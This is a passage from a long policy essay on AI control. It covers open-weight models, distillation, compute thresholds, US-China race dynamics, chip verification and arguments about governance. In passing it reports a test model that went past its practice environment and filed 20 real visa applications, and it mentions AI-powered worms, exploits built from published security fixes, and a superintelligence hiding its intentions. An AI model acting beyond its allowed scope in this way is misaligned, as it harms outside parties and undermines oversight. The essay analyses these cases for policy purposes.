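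The gap in ability between open models and the best models can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. AISI first estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models can handle doubles every eight months. At that rate, a four-month lead lets them handle tasks 1.4 times as long as open models can. AISI later estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which raises the factor to 1.8. AISI therefore declines to predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

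### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation helps open developers stay close to the leading models. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to predict them, as it would any other text. The cheaper model gets much of the benefit of the stronger model's expensive training without repeating it.

Distillation works even if the stronger model's weights are secret, as long as outsiders can use the model. They can't distil a model that its developer keeps for internal use, which may be one reason why open models keep up with public models better than with internal ones. The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. Closed models refuse many hacking requests, so a developer copying them would presumably collect few good answers to such requests.

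Any proposal to open up access to frontier models has to deal with distillation. Amodei has suggested that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop a better one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the company to release the model to the public during the wait. Outsiders could then see what the model can do, but rivals could also start distilling it sooner.

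### Hanson's argument from falling costs

Hanson argued in September 2026 that falling costs would force a regulator to watch ever more organisations. This would apply even if nobody published weights. The argument is strongest against laws that restrict every AI above a fixed level of ability. At first the regulator may need to watch only data centres with specialised chips, but soon other computers will be powerful enough. Hanson adds that no natural line divides AI from other software, so the regulator would have no obvious place to stop.

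He considers a law that covers only the most powerful systems at any time. That might work if stronger AIs could keep weaker ones in check. But if the law held back the leaders, everyone else would catch up, and the number of organisations at the frontier would still grow. He also doubts that a long pause would teach anyone much about controlling powerful AI, since people mostly learn to control things by trying to control examples of them.

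Hanson estimates that the price of answers falls about tenfold a year, and AISI's results suggest that it can fall even faster. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. This 45-fold difference is between the companies' advertised prices, which include any profit, and it leaves out tasks that the cheaper model sometimes failed. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, the cost fell only from $15.17 to $6.12.

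The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open model, so hosts have to compete on price, which pushes the price towards the cost of computing. None of those hosts has to recover the cost of training the model.

Training is a separate cost, and it falls as developers find better algorithms and data. A model that first takes 10^26 FLOP to train costs about $140 million at the rent assumed earlier. The table below shows how the cost of training an equally capable model would fall if that rent stayed constant and the compute needed fell by a factor of either three or six a year.

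| Years later | Price of a job that first cost $1,000 | Cost of training, 3x a year | Cost of training, 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $140 million | $140 million |
| 1 | $100 | $47 million | $23 million |
| 2 | $10 | $16 million | $3.9 million |
| 3 | $1 | $5.2 million | $650,000 |

After three years, almost anyone could afford the job. Training an equivalent model would still take a company or a well-funded laboratory if costs fell at the slower rate, but a university department might manage it at the faster one. Hanson is therefore right about rules on who may use a given ability, and partly right about rules on who may train a model that has it, since the number of developers to watch would also grow, but more slowly.

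His argument is weakest against rules on training the next frontier model. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, James Sanders, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, observes that advancing the frontier takes ever more compute, even as reaching any given capability takes less. Falling costs alone can't keep a company in the lead, because its rivals benefit from them too.

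### Fixed and moving thresholds

A compute threshold is a poor way to keep track of a capability whose cost is falling. The time it takes for a capability to drop out of the law is:

years = log(compute first needed ÷ threshold) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

A capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP falls below a 10^25 FLOP threshold after about 2.1 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or 1.3 years if it improves sixfold.

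A model below the European Union's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP has already outscored one above it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later and scored higher on the Capabilities Index (133 against 126), although it took only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. These figures imply that efficiency improved at least 2.8-fold a year, but one pair of models can't establish a trend, and OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of distilling its models. If DeepSeek did, some of the saving came from OpenAI's compute, which isn't counted in DeepSeek's total.

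Training DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of two models that AISI chose as possibly the best open-weight models at hacking, took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but officials first have to notice the model.

Lawmakers could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. Suppose the largest run takes 10^26 FLOP today and grows fourfold a year, and the fixed and moving thresholds both start at 10^25 FLOP. In two years, the largest run will take 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The moving threshold will have risen to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and will still cover only the largest developers. The fixed threshold will be 160 times smaller than the largest run and will probably cover many ordinary models.

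But the moving threshold stops covering old capabilities much sooner. A capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would fall below it in about eleven months with threefold gains in efficiency, and in less than nine months with sixfold gains.

Which threshold is better depends on the danger. A moving threshold suits dangers that only the most capable system poses, such as an AI that could outwit everyone guarding it or greatly speed up research on its own successors. It doesn't address misuse of skills that older models already have. A model that can help a criminal break into a hospital is still dangerous when a better one appears, unless the hospital has improved its defences. A fixed threshold keeps models with such skills under the law for longer, but it also covers more and more harmless models and still misses efficient or distilled ones. Testing for the dangerous skill itself would be more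 accurate than either threshold, but someone would have to find every model worth testing, which brings back Hanson's problem.

danielms draws a practical conclusion from the difference. Current open models aren't able to improve themselves in a runaway process, and developers outside the leading companies lack the compute to do it with them. Someone who fears that process most could therefore support stopping frontier development without banning open weights. The argument seems sound as far as it goes, but it offers no protection from people who misuse the models that are already public.

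### The open-weights letter

In July 2026 nearly 150 companies signed a letter against new restrictions on open-weight models. According to Tech Policy Press, the campaign arose because American officials had suggested they would restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones.

Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the signatories of a letter in favour of open models, and points out what some signatories stand to gain. Nvidia sells more chips if many small companies build AI. The letter describes distillation as ordinary practice, though OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of breaking its terms by doing it. Despite these interests, the newspaper agrees with the signatories that open models are worth having, partly because they stop one government from switching off another country's AI overnight.

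Supporters also say open models help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

Anthropic refused to sign. Amodei opposes a ban and calls unrestricted models a public good, but wants chip controls, compulsory safety tests and action against distillation. Hindustan Times objects that these measures favour companies that already have a lot of compute. Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, finds Anthropic's position ambiguous. The company said it supported open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but Alexander says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year.

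Tech Policy Press argues that a ban would be a terrible idea, but that developers of open models should not be excused from reducing foreseeable risks.

Ball, who favors rapid progress and now works at OpenAI, calls open weights "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in frontier models. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. Judging by the biggest companies' spending plans for 2026, investors don't seem discouraged so far. If Ball is right, open weights would slow frontier development while spreading less advanced models, which some advocates of a pause might welcome.

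Alexander himself is neutral. He thinks open weights probably can't last but doesn't want to spend political effort on banning them now. His reasons are mostly about timing:

- Closed models are about six months ahead, by his estimate, so if an open model could try to seize power, people would have seen the danger in closed models first and would have time to prepare.
- Governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first small one. Criminals with open models would probably cause a small disaster before a large one, and a ban would follow.
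- A superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to act, so people who fear a takeover can't wait for a warning and should save their influence for that.

Alexander admits that the second reason may fail for biological weapons. Attacks are rare, and AI might go from doubling their deadliness to multiplying it a thousandfold before anyone tried one. As an invented example, if people attempted an average of two attacks a year at random times and the jump took six months, there would be about a 37% chance of no attempt, and so no warning, in that time. He expects AI to make attempts more common, which would lower that chance.

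Another problem with waiting is that a ban after the first disaster would stop new releases but leave the model that caused it on thousands of private machines. Alexander's approach is reasonable if models improve gradually, because the last model released before the ban would be only a little more dangerous than the one that prompted it. If ability jumped suddenly, the ban would come after a much more dangerous model had already been released.

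### Which controls remain

Governments have the most control over an open model before its weights are published. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American companies permission under antitrust law to cooperate on security, in exchange for publishing capable open models on a regular schedule. Independent testers would assess each model's risks while the company could still decide not to publish it. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly doesn't currently cover open ones, according to The Next Web.

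An American law requiring developers to get a licence to publish weights might conflict with the First Amendment. In 2000 a federal appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the amendment protects source code because programmers use code to express ideas. Weights are less like speech in that nobody can read them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Such protections usually mean narrow criteria, quick decisions and access to a judge, so they would also limit an agency's power to stop a release by delaying it.

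Most of the leading open models come from China, where an American licence requirement has no force, but Beijing could restrict them itself. In July, Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports that Chinese regulators were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on sending weights abroad.

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether anyone could implement a ban on a model after its weights are published. A government could forbid companies to offer the model, but to remove every copy it would have to search private computers. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. Outsiders can still exert some control over the companies that host models, the supply of chips, and large-scale deployment.

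Most people who use a large open model don't own the machines to run it. They rent access from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, or from specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. These hosts can monitor use, ban customers and drop a model, much as the developer of a closed model can. A lot of activity goes through hosts. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed by OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models. But people planning crimes have the strongest reason to avoid a host that checks its customers, and they may find a less careful one in another country.

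A new open model may need a server full of expensive chips, so restricting chips can keep it away from some users, but only for a while. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. After that, a government that wanted to control the same capability by restricting chips would have to restrict gaming computers.

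**Large-scale deployment.** One person can run one copy of a model unnoticed, but running thousands takes far more computing power and is easier to detect. Cost is also some deterrent, though a weaker one as prices fall. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten thousand attempts would cost $460,000. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is worse at the task, they would cost about $12,000.

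Some harm can be done without a large deployment or a commercial host. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned browser security fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent the update to users, so the corrected code revealed flaws that users' browsers still had. Monitoring data centres would be unlikely to catch someone doing this on a rented server, but sending out updates sooner would leave less time for an attack.

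## Whether rival states would undo national controls

Neither American nor Chinese AI laws bind developers in the other country. Opponents of national controls conclude that a country that restricts its own companies merely loses the lead to one that doesn't. If they are right, even a well-written national law would fail, because developers elsewhere would build the dangerous model.

### Ferguson's two races

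According to Ferguson, as Wolf reported in The Irish Times in June 2026, the race with China keeps Washington from restraining the "mafia-like" race among American companies, so the two countries have to reach an agreement first. Wolf suggests an AI disarmament treaty, which he thinks could make everybody feel more secure.

Ferguson's account explains fairly well why Congress has done so little, but it is less convincing as a claim about all regulation. China has regulated AI throughout the race. Since 2023, companies there have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public chatbots that might influence public opinion. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. But the 2023 rules exempt research and internal use, so they restrict what a public chatbot may say without restricting the training of the next model. Rivalry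 seems to deter governments from slowing the development of frontier models much more than it deters them from regulating products.

A short pause would also erase only part of the American lead. The best Chinese open models trail the best American public models by roughly four to eight months, so a six-week delay would reduce the gap by between a sixth and a third. A year's pause would eliminate it if Chinese developers kept up their pace. Their progress might slow, though, because some of it may come from distilling American models, and a pause would leave them with fewer new ones to copy.

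Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent draws a different conclusion in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He says China is probably many years behind in chips, but he thinks American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against Chinese models that hackers are using.

### When racing is the best choice

The table shows why two governments might race even if both would prefer not to. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. Each cell lists the result for the United States first, then the result for China.

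| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both race and get 1, although both could have had 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

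The table assumes that whoever wins the race keeps control of the AI. Suppose instead that both governments believe a race might end with nobody in control, and that this risk costs each country 3 points on average, even if only one of them races:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

Now each country does best by matching the other, as was true for Grace's two developers over a wide range of risks. With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same.

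But fear of losing control prevents a race only if both governments share it. If only the United States is afraid, China still has the payoffs in the first table and races whatever the United States does. The United States then gets −3 by holding back and −2 by racing, so it races too.

Inspections could help even if neither government is afraid. Go back to the first table and suppose both countries have promised to hold back. Inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a cheat before it gains anything, and after that both countries race. The cheat can expect:

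*d* × 1 + (1 − *d*) × 5 = 5 − 4*d*

An honest country gets 3 points, so a country does worse on average by cheating if *d* is above 50%. If winning the race alone were worth 50 points instead of 5, inspectors would need to catch about 96% of cheats in time. The more a government expects to gain from winning, the better the inspections must be, which is a serious problem for a treaty on a technology that might transform the world economy.

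### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi was more cautious and said the two countries should keep AI under human control.

The US-China summit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). The two governments did agree to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Their official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), give the dialogue different names. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term,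 while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue".

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says the channel would require each government to have a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff for the job. Triolo thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger.

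The United States doesn't yet have the domestic system Triolo describes, since no federal law requires such reports. Until one does, the US government may learn about an incident from the news, at the same time as the Chinese government.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the dialogue would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and establish the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. On the day of the meeting, Trump told other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. A day later he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin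 but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The most specific result, according to Bessent, was the presidents' agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that American officials haven't said whether a commander must confirm every strike or only approve the operation as a whole. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control over AI but no limits on military systems. President Biden and Xi had already made a narrower promise in November 2024, that humans would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) also notes that neither side has explained how the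 new understanding would work.

Meanwhile, the United States and China continued to compete. Two Chinese ministries objected to the American rule of 16 November on remote access to advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

So far the United States and China have agreed to talk, but neither has accepted a binding limit on what it may build. Such a limit would forbid something specific, such as training runs above a certain size, and let each country check the other's compliance. Even the voluntary accord between the White House and six American companies is more specific than the agreements with China. According to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a Russian state media report that quotes the White House, the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the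 end of December and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks the dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. Talks that convinced both sides of the danger could change the game from the one in the first table to the one in the second, even before they signed a treaty.

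### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

To check a limit on training, inspectors could start by counting chips:

missing chips = chips made or imported − chips found − chips scrapped

Suppose a country has two million Nvidia H100s or equivalent chips, and a count misses 1% of them. The 20,000 missing chips could do 10^26 FLOP of training in about 145 days, so even a small counting error could hide a very large training run. Inspectors could track new chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but they would also have to find the chips already sold, including smuggled ones, and get access to Chinese chip factories.

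Inspectors could visit a data centre and check its chips against the country's declaration. This would require no new technology, but a government might refuse access to military sites. If those sites were exempt, the government could move its most dangerous work there.

To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors would need other tools. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use, on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Several of those that monitor computing are fairly mature:

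| Method | What inspectors would learn | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cloud billing records** | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Deployable now | They leave out companies that own their data centres |
| **Electricity monitoring** | Whether a large computing site is running | Deployable now for rough detection | It can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
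| **Software that recognises training** | What kind of work the chips are doing | Deployable now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has systematically tested it against disguised work |
| **Identity checks on cloud customers** | Who is behind a large order | Near-term | Customers can split an order among several providers |
| **Meters inside chips** | How many operations each chip has done | Needs research | No working prototype |

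Infrared cameras may also reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But Ansari found no published figures for how often monitoring power use would raise a false alarm. A treaty would need those figures, since a false accusation could restart the race.

Engineers have proposed several kinds of chip meter. One design spreads about 10,000 security blocks across the chip, and each block checks for a valid licence and counts down an allowance of computing. Each block would use up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion. Another design puts a single guard processor in a sealed case, where it inspects everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The case is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but the whole system would fail if someone defeated the guard processor.

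Ansari recommends that chips meet the standard the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on when it inspects nuclear plants, which is that inspectors can detect interference. A government could still break a chip's meter, but inspectors would know that it had. Ansari thinks a treaty most needs chip meters, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement built into the hardware, but these are also the least mature mechanisms. Existing tools work best when the operator cooperates, while a treaty has to work against a government that may be hiding something.

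A treaty's inspectors would also have to detect violations quickly. Nuclear inspectors may have weeks or months to notice missing material, but a site with 740,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about four days. Visits every few months wouldn't be enough.

### A draft treaty

Several researchers have proposed institutions for such a regime. Ansari describes Belfield's plan, which includes an AI agency modelled on the IAEA and a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2025, Aaron Scher and three co-authors from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further and drafted treaty articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

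The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other countries could join. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4. They would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Developers could do smaller runs, but would have to declare those above 10^22 FLOP and let inspectors monitor them. People could keep using today's AI.

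Members would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move the chips to declared sites, where inspectors could watch how their owners used them. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories and could investigate suspicious sites. At the speed assumed earlier, the largest cluster exempt from this rule, 16 H100s, would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so anyone cheating would have to combine many small clusters. The volunteers who trained Covenant-72B combined theirs over the internet, but each was expected to supply eight B200 chips, which do roughly the work of 18 H100s and so would exceed the limit.

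The limits have to be this strict because large clusters are so fast. The 20,000 missing chips in the earlier example could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours, so inspectors would have almost no time to react once the chips had left the declared sites.

Scher and his co-authors would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Members could use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, force against countries that refused to join and continued dangerous work. Scher and his co-authors concede that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this. Whatever form Trump's guardrails take, they are very unlikely to resemble the proposed treaty.

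### Two governments or a world government

Hanson predicts that AI regulation would need a world government. On Overcoming Bias, he argues that this holds even for a system that controlled only who could build the most powerful AI, because many nations would soon have to obey it. He points out that countries have mostly let global regulators scold and nudge, but not force anyone to comply. Supporters of a treaty reply that only American and Chinese companies are now big enough to matter, so an agreement between those two countries would be enough at first.

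The supporters seem to be right about a treaty between the United States and China. Each government already has courts and police that can stop its own companies. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow limited their missiles without any authority above them. Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to help with chips and the machines that make them, but that makes only four governments. Trump seems to distinguish a deal between two countries from global regulation, since he rejected "globalist regulation" and a day later offered guardrails that he and Xi would make, "the two of us".

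Hanson's objection is stronger for other countries. A country that never signed the treaty might see little difference between a world government and two superpowers that used force to decide who could own a few dozen chips. Some smaller powers want international rules. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" the day before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, but he would probably expect a say in writing the rules.

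How long "at first" would last depends mainly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If developers need three to six times less compute each year for a given ability, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^24 in 2.6 to 4.2 years. By then a country with a hundredth of the leaders' compute could train it, and so could a treaty member without exceeding the cap. For a treaty signed in January 2027, that would happen between summer 2029 and spring 2031. On the estimate that Ansari cites, chip meters would not be common until after that, in mid-2032 at the earliest, even if work on them began as soon as the treaty was signed.

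This is the main reason for the draft's ban on research. If the ban halved the pace of improvement, the period would double, to between five and eight years, which might be long enough for the meters to arrive. But a new training method is an idea that a few people can work out with modest equipment, and inspectors can't count ideas as they count chips. They would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies. In the United States, a ban on publishing such research would probably also face a First Amendment challenge.

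## Whether resistance to control supports or undercuts oversight

Cheaper training, copied model weights and rival states all make AI harder to control. People who agree about that still disagree about oversight, partly because some have a stronger claim in mind than others. The strong claim is that no government can affect what developers build. If that were true, governments couldn't make developers report incidents or admit auditors either, so compulsory oversight would fail along with control. Outsiders could still study any models they could get.

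The strong claim is hard to maintain after June 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 offline within hours. The weak claim, that control works on some developers for a while and with drawbacks, is much easier to believe, but it doesn't settle whether a particular rule would do more good than harm.

### Powerless and ruinous

Critics of AI regulation often say both that it can't work and that it would cripple the industry. The economist Albert Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, sorted the usual objections to reform into three types, which he developed in a 1991 book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction*. Each has a counterpart in the debate about AI:

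- **Perversity** means that a reform achieves the opposite of its aim, as when a strict AI law drives work to less careful developers.
- **Futility** means that it changes nothing important, as when a law forbids a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.
- **Jeopardy** means that it costs too much, typically by endangering something that people won earlier. R Street's complaint that the Sanders-Casar bill threatens free speech is an example.

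Hirschman noted that it is hard to argue at once that a reform will backfire badly and that it will have no effect, so different critics usually make the two arguments. Shorten (2015), in *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered*, sees a similar conflict between futility and jeopardy, since a reform with no effects can't endanger anything. He reports that Hirschman suspected critics of deliberately starting with futility and turning to the other arguments if the reform seemed to have effects, but Shorten thinks they may be sincere. The founders of effective accelerationism faced the same difficulty when they called control practically impossible but complained about its effects.

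But a rule can be useless for its purpose and still expensive, because it may bind only people who obey the law. The American limits on exporting encryption burdened companies that complied and barely hindered programmers abroad. Suppose an AI law halves the danger from developers who obey it and has no effect on anyone else:

reduction in total danger = share of danger from developers who obey × 50%

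The law cuts the total danger by 45% if those developers account for 90% of it, but by only 5% if they account for 10%, although they pay just as much to comply. If customers then move to developers who ignore the law, the total may rise.

This version of the argument is consistent, but it depends on where the danger comes from. The best-known incidents of 2026 came from large companies that would probably comply with oversight. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October. During a test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed.

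These companies look for such incidents and publish some of them, so the public record probably understates what happens elsewhere. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, are more worried by an experiment from June 2026. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that models anyone can download and run could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device, and that the worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. A rule that covers only a few large companies would do little to prevent such a worm.

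Identifying an argument as one of Hirschman's three objections doesn't refute it. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) finds that people often make these objections without evidence, but that evidence sometimes supports them. Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, points out that Hirschman also criticises progressives for bad habits, including warning about the perils of inaction and claiming that nobody can hold back the march of history. Advocates of oversight often use the first argument, and accelerationists often use the second.

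### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sees a reason for much stronger governance if people can't control what they invent. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

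Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. He thinks it was luck that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Three things make the present world semi-anarchic:

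- States can't reliably stop a person or small group from doing something that nearly everybody condemns.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve problems that require all of them to cooperate.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that destructive few. If exactly one in a million does, and *N* people can use a weapon, the chance that at least one of them wants to destroy civilisation is:

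1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*N*

If one person in a million would cause mass destruction at any cost to themselves, the chance that a group includes at least one such person is about 0.1% for a thousand people, 10% for 100,000 and 63% for a million, and close to certain for ten million. Threats of punishment would do little to deter people who accept any cost. Dispersal is therefore a reason to want more control, although accelerationists usually cite it as a reason to abandon control. AI resembles both of Bostrom's bombs, one that requires plutonium and one that can be made from common materials such as glass. The chips for frontier training are scarce, like plutonium, but published weights are nearly as easy to get as glass.

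Bostrom thinks that if everyone had such a weapon, only extremely effective preventive policing could save civilisation. In his example, everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI would examine the recordings in real time. Anything suspicious would go to an officer, who could question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

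*Existential security* (Hobson, 2023) treats the prospect of "pervasive planetary surveillance" as the most dramatic sign yet of where an uncritical faith in security may lead. Whoever ran such a system would have enormous power, and governments already resist limits on such uses of AI. Anthropic's contract with the US Department of War barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance. In Mounk's interview *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball says that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, found the contract's restrictions too onerous. Anthropic would not give up the limit on surveillance, and the department declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 the White House's AI task force put Michael in charge of designing how AI companies report incidents.

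Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

Bostrom could accept much of this criticism. He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, which criticises his remedy, accepts that he offers only a "pro tanto" reason for surveillance and global governance, one that other reasons may outweigh.

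A more basic difficulty is that people may be unable to get what Bostrom argues they would need. If governments can't control AI, they are unlikely to agree on an AI system that watches everyone on Earth. Bostrom's milder suggestions suit AI better. To guard against engineered viruses, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else had to own a DNA synthesis machine. Similarly, developers could host models with dangerous skills and keep the weights private.

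### Suleyman on containment

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later led Microsoft's AI division, took a similar position in *The Coming Wave* (2023). He defines containment as the ability to monitor, restrict and, if necessary, shut down a technology. He thinks containment looks impossible for AI and synthetic biology, because useful technologies have nearly always spread, and because profit, national rivalry and open research drive these two forward. He also thinks it is necessary, because he expects a catastrophe without it. Bentley University's *We can’t stop AI, but here’s how we might shape its effects* (2023) highlights the book's argument that new technologies empower each other, which suggests that containing AI alone might not be enough.

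Suleyman's claims that containment is impossible and that we must achieve it are inconsistent if read literally, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. They make sense if he means that containment is impossible with today's institutions but that people could build better ones. He proposes safety research, audits, treaties and the use of choke points such as chip supply to gain time, and most of these measures would be useful even if together they never achieved containment.

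Suleyman's critics can still deny that containment is necessary. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely has little reason to attempt something so difficult, especially since Suleyman himself fears that governments might build a surveillance state while trying to achieve it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge observed that while a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from unsurfaced roads.

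If AI gets harder to control every year, the dilemma is a reason to act early. But early rules are based on poor knowledge, and a car law written to deal with dust would have done nothing about crashes. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct when they turn out to be mistaken. The American rules on recombinant DNA fit this advice, since they started strict and were loosened after about three years. Hanson warns that regulators don't always give up powers so readily. It may therefore be safer to write AI rules that expire unless the legislature renews them.

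Governments that act late may act in a panic. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, Ball says he had long feared that once AI's dangers became visible in a "sufficiently photogenic way", policymakers would push for much stricter rules than he thinks necessary. He says Claude Mythos Preview made many powerful people in Washington aware of the dangers.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects a similar reaction on a larger scale. States have repeatedly taken over technologies that threatened their monopoly on violence, and he thinks they will try again as dangerous AI spreads to ordinary computers. He considers this unavoidable, but wants security measures that distribute some of the power. If Ball and Leicht are right, people who reject moderate oversight because AI resists control may end up with harsher control later.

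### Registration, reports and audits

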